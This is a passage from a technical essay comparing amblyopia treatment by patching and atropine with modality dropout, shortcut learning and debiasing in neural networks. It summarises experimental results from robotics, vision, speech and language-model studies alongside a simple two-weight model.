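The last column is a frozen test in which the strong channel has become misleading. Right after covering, the model barely gets the sign of the answer right. Further training on both channels makes the model much more robust, so in this example the gain from covering lasts and grows. The large signal that gave x_s its early lead also causes x_s to receive most of the correction.

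Covering x_s in only some of the examples leads to weights of 0 and 1 at any dose, as the earlier analysis of blanking implies, and the dose affects only how fast the weights get there. Near the end of training, covering half the examples closes the remaining distance about five times as fast as covering 10%, and about 50 times as fast as covering 1%. Once the weights are at 0 and 1, permanently uncovering x_s doesn't change them, because no error remains.

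#### What brings the old solution back

The gain lasts only if many pairs of weights give the right answer and training favours none of them. Weight decay favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data, which is 0.3 and 0.1, so it slowly moves the model back there. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, the two channels contribute roughly equally after about 6,900 steps. After twice as many steps, the strong channel's share of the answer has risen to 70%.

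Noise in the weaker channel has a similar effect, because the best solution ignores a noisy channel when an exact one is always available. Suppose the noise has a tenth of the signal's variance and the learning rate is 0.01. After uncovering, training corrects almost all of the overshoot in about 40 steps, which leaves w_w at about 0.8. It then falls towards zero, halving roughly every 770 steps, so a developer who tested the model after 50 steps would wrongly conclude that the treatment had lasted.

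The usual loss for classifiers does not penalise overshooting. When the strong channel returns, a classifier that is already confident in the right label has almost no error, even if both channels support that label more strongly than necessary, so nothing pushes w_s down. The small remaining error increases both weights, and each update adds nine times as much to the strong channel's contribution as to the weaker one's. Covering can therefore build up a classifier's weaker channel without reducing the influence of the dominant one.

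### Targeted Modality Dropout

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that reduced covering towards the end of training and tracked how the model's attention changed. The researchers trained a two-armed robot on human demonstrations. Its control model, or policy, receives written instructions, images from three cameras, and the electric currents in the robot's motors, which indicate contact and force. With ordinary training, the policy paid most of its attention to vision.

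Attention here means the weights that determine how much the policy draws on each piece of input when it computes an action. The researchers averaged these weights over the layers that produce the actions and calculated each modality's share:

p_m = (attention to modality m) / (attention to all three modalities)

Targeted Modality Dropout (TMD) uses these shares to choose what to cover. Each training step works as follows:

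1. Take the modality that had the largest share in the previous step.
2. In each training example, blank all of that modality with probability ρ.
3. Run the policy on the partly blanked examples and calculate the new shares.
4. Update the policy to reduce its errors and make the shares more equal.

The loss that training minimises is

loss = task loss − λH

where H = −Σ p_m log p_m is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when each modality gets a third of the attention. The researchers set λ to 0.001 throughout training.

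The blanking probability ρ started at zero, reached 0.6 by step 60,000, and fell back to zero between steps 240,000 and 300,000, when training ended. While blanking was in use, the method chose vision as the input to blank in 51% of steps, motor currents in 45% and language in 5%, so at the peak the policy trained without vision in roughly 31% of examples. For comparison, Shikada and colleagues trained another policy with the same schedule but chose the modality to blank at random and left out the entropy term.

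#### What the robot could do

The researchers tested each policy five times on each of six tasks. In the vision-loss test, the policy had a 10% chance of receiving no camera images each time it generated its next short sequence of movements. They skipped this test for the random-dropout policy because it failed most tasks even with every input available.

| Successes out of 5 | Ordinary, all inputs | Ordinary, vision loss | TMD, all inputs | TMD, vision loss | Random dropout, all inputs |
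|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

Under vision loss, the difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to be due to chance, although five trials are too few to show much about any one task. The treated policy also moved more smoothly. When a movement plan made without images took effect, the robot's commands jumped on average 2.3 times as much as for a plan made with images, compared with 3.1 times for the ordinary policy.

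This shows that the treated policy can cope with missing images, though part of its advantage may come from having trained on blank images, which the ordinary policy never did. With every input present, the two policies succeeded about equally often, so restoring vision did no overall harm in the frozen test. But the researchers did not test misleading images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the treated policy relies less on vision when vision is available.

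#### Where the attention went

The attention shares give some evidence about what happened as vision returned. Vision's share fell from 0.37 before blanking to 0.19 during it, and was back at 0.37 at the end. The final shares for language (0.29) and motor currents (0.34) were also the same as before blanking.

The policy ended up balanced, but blanking can't be credited for this, because the entropy term had already produced that balance before any blanking and was still active at the end. Blanking lowered attention to vision further, but this effect disappeared as blanking stopped.

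The random-dropout policy had no entropy term and ended training with 95% of its attention on vision. A return of reliance would look like this, but vision seems to have stayed dominant throughout training, so there may have been little improvement to lose. As Shikada and colleagues acknowledge, the two treated policies differed in how they chose what to blank and in whether they had the entropy term. A policy with the entropy term and no blanking would show how much blanking contributed.

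Attention is also an imperfect measure of reliance. An earlier part of the policy mixes information from the images and the instructions, so attention to "language" may include visual information. A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect on the robot's movements. The entropy term directly rewards equal attention shares, so training can equalize them without equalizing how much the policy depends on each input. A more informative test would change only the images and measure how much the robot's actions change.

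Like FACTR, TMD fully uncovered the input only at the final step. It blanked the input less and less often over the last 60,000 steps, so the taper was slow, with no follow-up period.

### Whether hiding a cue teaches a model to distrust it

If an example lacks the shortcut, the model has to use something else, but the example gives no evidence that the shortcut is wrong. A counterexample gives that evidence because the shortcut is present and points to the wrong answer.

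Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested the effect of training without a shortcut. In one experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, 60% of which had a small added box whose position indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes, froze its weights, and tested it on images with no box, images with a correctly placed box, images with a randomly placed box, and images where the box indicated one class but the picture showed another. In the last test, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the box.

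| Treatment | No box (%) | Correct box (%) | Random box (%) | Correct box, wrong image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The first column would reassure a developer who tested only on clean images. The networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way could recognise the objects, but when the box returned, their predictions followed it and depended little on the picture.

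In the original training, 40% of the images had no box, so the network had in effect received part-time covering from the start. It learned to recognise objects in those images but still used the box whenever there was one. The two-weight model predicts this for a classifier. This is a serious problem for modality dropout as a way to reduce shortcut reliance, because blanking an input in some examples can teach a network to manage without it, yet leave the network just as likely to follow it when it is present.

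Last-layer retraining did badly here despite its success on Waterbirds, probably because the retraining data differed. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on birds against both kinds of background, so the background was present but did not help predict the label. Lubana and colleagues retrained on images with no box, so the retraining put no pressure on the last layer to reduce the weight of the features that detect the box.

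#### What did change the network

Fine-tuning did make the network ignore the box in two cases. One was when the learning rate was large, though this can destroy useful features from the original training. The other was when the box had predicted the class in every original image. That network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so it had to develop new features to classify images without boxes. In other cases, the network may have kept using the shortcut because it had already learned enough about the objects to do fairly well on clean images without changing much.

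Lubana and colleagues explain the results by blending the weights of two networks in different proportions. If every blend also has low error, the networks are linearly connected. The researchers conjecture that networks that aren't linearly connected rely on different features. Gentle fine-tuning usually left a network connected to its starting point and still dependent on the box.

Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning, a remedy for shortcut reliance, adds two terms to the loss. One raises the error of blends between the old and new weights, which drives the network away from its old solution. The other makes the network's average features for each class similar with and without the box that serves as the shortcut, which steers the network towards a solution that ignores the box. This requires images both with and without the box. The method worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 but was less successful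 on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original CIFAR-100 images had boxes, accuracy after fine-tuning was 72.9% with a correct box and 23.2% with a random one.

#### Missing cues against misleading ones

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, directly compared hiding a shortcut with contradicting it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a faint square in the corner of every car image. To measure reliance on the square, they added it to 9,000 test images of other objects and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed for 33.5% of the images, up from 1.2% before the networks had trained on the square.

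The researchers then tried to correct the networks with 10, 50 or 200 added images. In two conditions, half of these images were cars without the square and half were other objects. The other objects had the square in one condition (counterexamples) but not in the other, and the images and labels were otherwise identical. A third condition added random images instead. All three also included ordinary training images, and the researchers repeated the comparison on five separately trained networks.

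| Added images | Fall with counterexamples (points) | Fall with the square absent (points) | Fall with random images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

Images without the square worked no better than random ones, and adding more of them did not help. The fall of about eight points in both conditions probably came from the ordinary training that all the networks received. Counterexamples worked better as their number grew, and with 50 images they beat the matched images in all five networks. They also raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%.

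Even so, after 50 counterexamples the networks still changed 10.1% of their predictions when the square appeared, well above the original 1.2%. The researchers also had to know about the square to make the counterexamples. They stopped after the correction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks would go back to relying on the square if trained again on cars with squares.

The two-weight model gives the same ranking. Covering x_s leaves w_s at 0.3. If x_s instead points the wrong way in some examples and the right way in others, no nonzero value of w_s fits both, so training moves it to zero.

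Hiding a cue can still work. MaskTune passed its reversed-shortcut test, perhaps because training on masked images also disrupted the features that detected the shortcut, but a developer can't count on that side effect.

### What a corrected model still contains

A model can stop following a shortcut and still detect it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examined this in language models that judge whether one sentence implies another. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" when the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut fails for pairs such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor".

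The methods they tested are forms of debiasing, which is training intended to reduce reliance on an unwanted pattern. Each uses a weak model that learns the shortcut. One method, for instance, multiplies an example's importance by

(1 − p_b)^γ

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. Examples that the shortcut solves then count for little, and a higher γ strengthens the effect.

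Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect word overlap from each model's internal features. They used a compression measure to score how easily the probe could do this, where 1 means the features don't help and higher scores mean the overlap is easier to detect. A language model scored 1.9 before it learned the task and 3.2 after ordinary training, while eight debiased models scored between 3.6 and 4.9. The debiased models were also more accurate on pairs where the overlap was misleading, at 53% to 75% compared with 39% after ordinary training. Raising γ made the overlap even easier to detect.

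The models that followed the shortcut less often also encoded it more clearly. On another dataset, however, two of the seven debiased models encoded the shortcut less clearly than the ordinary model but still handled misleading pairs better. For a shortcut based on negative words, better performance correlated with clearer encoding on two datasets, but the correlation was weakly negative on a third.

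Encoding a shortcut is not necessarily a fault. A model may need to detect word overlap to discount it, and overlap can be useful when combined with word order. The concern is that if the feature is already there, later training only has to increase its weight, which is much quicker than learning it again.

Social bias in language models persists in a similar way. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 versions of models saved at different stages of training, measuring how often each preferred stereotyped sentences to matching ones that reversed the stereotype. In one model, the preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, including those that teach a model to follow instructions, changed it little.

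The researchers tested whether the internal causes had changed by disrupting a model's processing of words such as "Italy" and then restoring its internal signals one place at a time. The places where this brought back the stereotyped preference were largely the same before and after the later training. Yahia and colleagues conclude that debiasing has to happen during pre-training. They found that ordinary later training leaves the bias in place, but they did not test later training designed to remove it. Changing the pre-training data did not reliably help either, as the bias was broadly similar across 25 different mixtures of text.

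#### Editing the weights directly

An alternative is to find the internal signals behind an unwanted dependence and remove them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWEET* with language models that solve mathematics problems. These models often fail when an irrelevant fact is added to a problem. The researchers took up to 20 problems that a model solved only without the added fact and compared its internal activity with and without it. They used this comparison to identify patterns associated with distraction, then edited the weights of the parts of the model that contributed most to those patterns.

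Across five models and five sets of problems, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points when irrelevant facts were present and by 2 points when they were not. The edits succeeded on the frozen test, because the distraction was present and the edited weights did not change. They also required no covering and no further training. Fu and colleagues point out that better accuracy alone doesn't show whether a method has corrected a dependence or merely compensated for it, so they checked that their edits suppressed the distracted reasoning itself. They did not train the edited models further, so it's unclear how long the correction would last.

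### Fine-tuning after debiasing

None of the experiments above covers a dominant input, uncovers it completely and then continues training for a long time. The closest evidence comes from language models that researchers debiased by other means and then fine-tuned without protection.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) found that some of the benefit of discouraging a shortcut survives later training that no longer discourages it. One task was to detect hate speech. Models often learn to treat words such as "Muslim" as signs of hate, and so flag harmless sentences like "I am a Muslim". In a first stage of training, the researchers penalised the model according to how much its prediction changed when they removed such a word. They then replaced the final layer and trained the model on new posts from the same collection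 without the penalty.

The table shows the gaps in false alarms between sentences that mention particular groups and sentences in general, so a smaller gap is better. The last column shows accuracy on harmless newspaper sentences that mention these groups.

| Treatment | Gap on template sentences | Gap on real posts | Accuracy on news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either stage | 17.7 | 37.4 | 75.4 |
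| First stage only | 10.0 | 34.3 | 81.4 |
| During the final training | 4.8 | 18.7 | 84.1 |

If the bottom row is the best that treatment can do, early treatment kept about 60% of the possible benefit on template sentences and 70% on news. On real posts it kept only about a sixth, a difference small enough to be noise. The comparison is rough because the model in the bottom row was trained in only one stage and on half as many posts. Still, some of the correction lasted while the model trained on data containing the misleading words, which has not been shown for most covering methods.

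Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested three methods for reducing gender bias on seven language models. One removed gender information from the models' internal features, another trained them on text with the gendered words swapped, and the third, called dropout, switched off more of their internal units at random during extra training, without hiding any particular input. All three reduced bias in the language models themselves.

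The researchers then fine-tuned the models on three tasks, including predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The training data for all three contained many more masculine words than feminine ones. On two tasks, the treated models generally ended up more biased than untreated ones. They were less biased on the third, but it had only 5,700 training examples, while the others each had more than 250,000, so the models had less opportunity to relearn the bias.

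Kaneko and colleagues also followed two of the models through 5,500 steps of fine-tuning and measured bias every 500 steps. It rose in both the treated and untreated versions. They describe this as relearning, but some of the rise may come from learning the task, since a model that can't yet predict occupations has little opportunity to do so unfairly. The comparison with untreated models is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the earlier treatment gave little protection.

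Kaneko and colleagues argue that Jin and colleagues were too optimistic because they tested only one language model and two datasets on gender stereotypes. The treatments also had different targets. In the hate-speech experiment, Jin and colleagues changed how the model used certain words for a task, then trained it further on the same task. Kaneko and colleagues changed general associations between words, then taught the models new tasks from data that contained the bias. A correction probably lasts longer when it applies to the task the model goes on learning, but neither study varied this while keeping the treatment the same.

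## What covering the dominant input can damage

Patching and atropine put a healthy eye at a disadvantage, so doctors have to monitor that eye as well as the amblyopic one. A model's dominant input is often useful too. Hiding it can lower the model's accuracy, shift its reliance to a different shortcut or introduce a bias that ordinary training would not have produced.

### Vision loss in the treated eye

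Reverse amblyopia is amblyopia that develops in the fellow eye during treatment. Patil, Meenakshi and Surendran (2010) recount in *Refractory reverse amblyopia with atropine penalization* that in PEDIG's 2002 trial, 47 of 204 children on atropine had lost at least one line of acuity in that eye by six months. Of the 45 who were re-examined, 40 had regained their starting acuity and five were still one line short. Only one child needed treatment for the loss.

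Most of the 47 probably never had reverse amblyopia. A farsighted eye can focus to make up for glasses that are too weak. Atropine prevents this, so the eye chart looks blurred even though the brain processes the eye's signal as well as before. PEDIG attributed most of the losses to this effect. To tell this blur from reverse amblyopia, a doctor has to retest the eye with the full lens correction, preferably after the drug has worn off.

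Patil and colleagues cite a series of 133 patients treated with atropine, patching or both, in which eight (6%) developed true reverse amblyopia. All eight recovered, six just by stopping atropine and two with patching. Replacing the fellow eye's corrective lens with a plain one during atropine treatment seems to increase the risk, though the evidence is mainly individual cases. PEDIG's trial of atropine with a plain lens found no lasting loss among 180 children after 18 weeks.

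Patil and colleagues' own patient fared worse. She was a four-year-old girl with 20/20 vision in her right eye and 20/80 in her left, which turned inward. She had not kept up with patching, so her doctors prescribed daily atropine for the right eye. Three months later, the left eye had improved to 20/30, but the right had fallen to 20/120 and begun to turn inward. The doctors ruled out an incorrect glasses prescription as the cause, stopped the atropine and treated the left eye instead, which included patching it for six hours a day for more than a year. The left eye reached 20/20, but the right never got beyond 20/60, so the treatment had in effect moved the amblyopia from the left eye to the right.

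Patching seems to carry a similarly low risk. In the trial of 36 children that Martinez-Perez and Oliveira review, neither patching nor atropine caused reverse amblyopia, but a trial that small could easily miss a complication that affects one child in twenty. According to HealthDay's *Amblyopia Tx at Young Age Results in Good Vision Later*, children in PEDIG's 2002 trial had about equally good vision in their fellow eyes at age 15, whichever treatment they had first received. This suggests that neither treatment is much worse for the fellow eye than the other, but without an untreated group, the trial can't rule out a small harm from both.

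The main safeguard is to check the fellow eye regularly and stop treatment if its vision gets worse. The high recovery rate suggests this usually works, although nobody has established how often to check. The girl's vision fell by almost eight lines between two visits three months apart.

### Accuracy when every input is present

Hiding an input during training prepares a model to work without it, but may make the model worse at using all its inputs together. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *AffectVerse*, using a model that recognises emotions from video, sound and text. The model includes a module that predicts how the video and sound will continue. During training, the researchers randomly withheld either the video or the sound from this module, at three rates.

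The first two columns of results in the table come from their measurements, and the last adds them together.

| Dropout rate | Loss with every input present (points) | Further loss when an input is missing (points) | Total loss when an input is missing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 15% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence for choosing the 15% rate than they suggest. With an input missing, the model does no better at 30% than at 15%. The researchers present the 30% rate as a trade of accuracy for robustness because it leaves the smallest gap between scores with complete and incomplete inputs, but the gap shrinks from 1.9 to 0.7 points only because the score with complete inputs falls.

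Even the 15% rate lowers performance when no input is missing, so by these figures it helps overall only if an input is missing more than about 18% of the time. The benefit also varies by task. On one collection of clips, the finished model still lost about six points when either sound or video was missing, while on another it lost almost nothing without video.

The tradeoff can be much better. *ECG-R1* (2026) describes a model that interprets heart recordings supplied both as a series of measurements and as an image. Dropout during training lowered its diagnostic accuracy by 1.7 points when both inputs were present, but raised it from 36.8% to 77.9% when the image was missing. Dropout therefore raises the model's overall accuracy if the image is missing in more than about 4% of cases.

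In the motion-sensor study by Liang and colleagues, dropout did not measurably lower accuracy when every input was present, but the study was too small to rule out a drop as slight as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

The damage is hardest to avoid when the dominant input carries information that the others lack. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured tint. The networks scored 99.2% while the shortcuts held, but the animals' appearance alone supported only about 73%. A developer who makes such a network ignore all four shortcuts gives up most of that difference. This is worthwhile if the shortcuts will fail in use, but if they will stay reliable, PDMP's argument applies, and the more accurate channel should lead.

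A moderate dropout rate is the simplest way to limit the damage, and the emotion-recognition results support it, though for only one model. Developers should also check individual tasks, because average performance can stay the same even when a model loses a skill. The robot trained with Targeted Modality Dropout did as well overall as the one trained normally, but it never managed to close a zipper.

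### A move to another shortcut

Covering one shortcut may leave a model dependent on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for training models to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. Neither matches in only 0.25% of them, or about 20 of the 8,000 images listed in the paper's supplement.

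The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of images, then how far it falls when the background, the object or both are misleading. Cutout blanks random patches of each image, and CutMix replaces a patch with part of another image. Group DRO uses labels for one or both shortcuts to train the network to do well on the group of images where it performs worst.

| Training | Usual images (%) | Fall, background misleads (points) | Fall, object misleads (points) | Fall, both mislead (points) |
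|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the harm from the other, but it still reduced the harm in the worst case, when both were misleading. Cutout is the only method in the table that just covers part of the image, and it had little effect. Most of the evidence from UrbanCars is therefore about other ways of discouraging a shortcut.

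Methods like MaskTune cover whatever a trained model relies on, and that may depend on how long the model has trained. After one epoch of ordinary training, one network's answers matched the background in 83% of test images and the object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. When that first stage lasted one epoch, the method reduced reliance on the background but not on the object. When it lasted two, the result was the reverse.

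Li and colleagues also found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network often labelled other objects as cartons.

The evidence that fixing one shortcut worsens another is weaker there. Training on altered backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the difference is three photographs. The watermark's effect across all classes shrank slightly.

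#### Why one group can get worse

*MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, called the effects of their interaction unknown. Alavi has since worked them out for a simple model that adds up the evidence from each cue. A cue that matches the answer with probability ρ counts for

strength = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

and the model is right when

(strength of the real feature) + (shortcuts that agree) − (shortcuts that mislead) > 0

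Suppose a car's shape identifies its type 92% of the time, the background 95% and the object 90%. Their strengths are 2.4, 2.9 and 2.2. If only the background misleads, the total is 2.4 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.7, and the model is right. If training makes the model ignore the object, which had been offsetting the misleading background, the total falls to −0.5 and the model is wrong.

When the background and the object both mislead, ignoring the object raises the total from −2.7 to −0.5, which still gives the wrong answer. Ignoring the background instead leaves 2.4 for the car's shape against 2.2 for the object, so the shape always outweighs the object. In this model, performance on the worst group never drops as the developer covers more shortcuts, and covering the strongest ones may be enough.

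The model's reliance on the background did not grow in this example, so some of what researchers describe as a move to another shortcut may be the loss of a shortcut that happened to help. A model can still shift to another shortcut, though. In the two-weight model, covering a perfect shortcut brings back the error, and training on that error can strengthen a second shortcut just as it can strengthen a useful feature. MaskTune's failure with two coloured patches looks more like this kind of shift.

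Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Editing the training images so that the background no longer predicted the label lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Doing the same to the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. These losses were much smaller than the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after the background edit and to 85.8% after the watermark edit. It reached 98.2% when neither shortcut predicted the label.

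The damage was larger with more shortcuts. When Alavi added eight shortcuts to the photographs of cats and dogs and neutralised four, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

#### Dealing with several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on the same features, using images altered to disrupt a different shortcut for each layer. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The method did well on UrbanCars, and on ImageNet it reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds at the same time. However, the developer has to know every shortcut in advance.

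Alavi's procedure, PEEL, searches for shortcuts. It tries edits, measures how much each changes the model's output, retrains on the ones that matter, and repeats until no edit has more effect than an irrelevant one. On UrbanCars it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, but it used edits built for that dataset. A version that used AI-generated edits reached 72.0%, and on the CelebA hair-colour task it did slightly worse than ordinary training. On the three datasets where Alavi could compare the two kinds of edit, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the checks changed the kind of background.

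PEEL can also miss a shortcut if nobody proposes an edit for it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones, and that the usual tests check only the known ones. Using a larger model offers no clear protection either. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models that learn from examples in their prompts, reports that larger models were often more prone to shortcuts.

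### Biases created by the mask

Covering an input during training teaches a model to rely on it less, which is a problem if that input is already the weaker one. Models that transcribe speech from sound and video of the speaker rely mainly on sound, but lip movements help when the recording is noisy or people talk over each other. Developers often blank video frames in training because frames can go missing in use. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, found that this made Mandarin transcription models rely less on the video.

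The table shows the percentage of characters each model got wrong. Distillation here means training a model to imitate the internal features of another.

| Training | Complete video | Half the frames missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Sound and complete video | 21.1 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Frames blanked in every example | 23.3 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| Frames blanked in half the examples | 21.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
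| The same, starting from the model trained on complete video | 21.5 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| The same, with distillation | 21.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |

With complete video, the ordinary model's error rate was 4.0 points lower than the sound-only model's. Blanking frames in every example reduced that advantage to 1.9 points, so the model lost about half the benefit of seeing the speaker. As Dai and colleagues increased the blanking rate, the model's transcripts and internal features became more like those of the sound-only model.

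Methods that blank every input equally often call for care because they also cover the weaker input, which is like patching the amblyopic eye. Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blanking the dominant input instead slightly improved results with complete data.

Their remedy uses the model trained on complete video as a teacher. A copy of it trains on videos with missing frames, while an extra penalty keeps its internal features close to those the teacher produces from the full video. This removed the loss on complete video and gave the best results of any model in the table when half the frames were missing. But most of the recovery came from the simpler change of leaving half the examples intact, which regained 1.5 of the 2.1 points lost to blanking. Distillation itself added only 0.4.

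Distillation suits this problem because the teacher already balances sound and video well. A teacher that relied on a shortcut would pass that reliance on to the student, so distillation is a poor fit when a developer covers an input to change what the model relies on.

A mask can also damage the feature it is supposed to protect. Alavi simulated this in the bird photographs by replacing some birds with the wrong kind while keeping the original label. When only the background was neutralised, a 5% rate of such errors cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The errors did less harm when Alavi neutralised the watermark too, because the model then had no shortcut to use instead of the bird.

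Checking a sample of the altered images can prevent this. In Alavi's test, the check caught the bird replacements and PEEL reached 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without it. The errors were unusually easy to catch because every replacement was wrong. Automatic checking can be much less reliable. When Alavi trained another network to propose edits, it painted over the objects themselves, and an image-and-text model meant to reject such edits accepted 79% to 92% of them.

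## Where the comparison holds, where it fails and how to test it

The comparison between amblyopia and trained models is weaker at some points than at others. One weak point is that a patch covers only one eye, while a mask used in training can cover what the model should learn.

| Point | Amblyopia | Trained model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of neglect | Competition between the eyes, plus active suppression | Competition to reduce a shared error | Partly |
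| Dominant channel | A true image of the same scene | A reliable signal or a misleading shortcut | Only for a reliable signal |
| Aim | Use of both eyes together | Joint use, or an end to reliance on the shortcut | Only for joint use |
| Covering one channel alone | Easy | Easy for separate inputs, often hard within text or images | Depends on the channel |
| After treatment | Learning continues | Learning may stop | Only if training continues |
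| Untreated comparison | Needs other children | Needs only a copy of the model | No, which makes models easier to study |

### Joint use or an end to reliance

The most important difference is that developers don't always share the eye doctor's aim of getting the learner to use both channels. A developer whose robot underuses its force sensors does share that aim, but one whose model labels cows by the grass around them wants the model to stop using the grass. Patching offers little guidance in the second case, because a child who stopped using the fellow eye would have reverse amblyopia.

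The two aims call for different covers. Setting an input to zero is a poor imitation of a patch because, as Fong and colleagues point out, the retina keeps firing behind a patch. When Achille and colleagues simulated deprivation, they used noise rather than a constant blank, because a network that sees only blanks soon learns a trivial solution and then can't learn from new data. That problem may not arise when a second channel stays visible, but the choice between blanks and noise still matters.

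In the two-weight model, blanking the strong channel leaves its weight unchanged. Suppose the developer instead swaps in the strong signal from another example, chosen at random. The signal is now unrelated to the answer, so any weight on it adds error, and the average update to w_s is proportional to

−w_s x_s²

Swapping shrinks w_s, the weight on the strong signal, towards zero. If the strong signal is three times the size of the weaker one, w_s approaches zero nine times as fast as w_w, the weight on the weaker signal, approaches its own target. Swapping therefore suits a shortcut, while blanking or blurring suits a channel the developer wants to keep.

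Text is harder to cover because its features overlap. *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025) hides parts of the text while training a model on images and text, so that the model has to use the image more. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) leaves all the text visible but trains the model only on the words that the image helps to predict. The model then attended more to images, and its scores on text-only tests hardly changed. Choosing what a model learns from may be a good substitute for covering when a developer can't separate the channels.

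### Where the brain behaves differently

Covering the weaker eye, a treatment called inverse occlusion, can improve the balance between the eyes. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with a study of this treatment in children of similar age. Inverse occlusion raised the balance point, which is about 0.93 in adults with normal vision, by an average of 0.11, whereas patching the fellow eye hardly changed it.

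The two-weight model predicts the opposite, because covering the weaker channel leaves w_w unchanged and gives the strong channel more to learn. The brain must have some other way of adjusting the balance, so a result about suppression in children may not carry over to a network.

In the Martinos Center's *Rethinking Lazy Eye*, a researcher suggests that the neglected brain circuits now support other visual functions, so treatment may have to undo old adaptations as well as train the eye. A network's units could also come to serve other functions, but a developer can return to a copy saved before that happened.

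### Researchers who make the comparison

Researchers who compare amblyopia with network training have mostly built networks to explain the condition, not to borrow its treatment. Sohn and Sanger (2021) come closest to simulating a patch in *Constraint-induced intervention as an emergent phenomenon from synaptic competition in biological systems*. They mainly study a therapy for people with one weak arm, in which the therapist restrains the stronger arm, but they apply the same model to the eyes.

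In the model, two input neurons compete to drive one output neuron. A connection strengthens when its input fires just before the output and weakens when the timing is unrelated. The stronger connection triggers most of the output's firing, so its input usually fires just before the output and the connection stays stronger. Blocking the dominant input lets the weaker connection grow. If the weaker connection has clearly overtaken the other when the block ends, it stays stronger after both inputs return.

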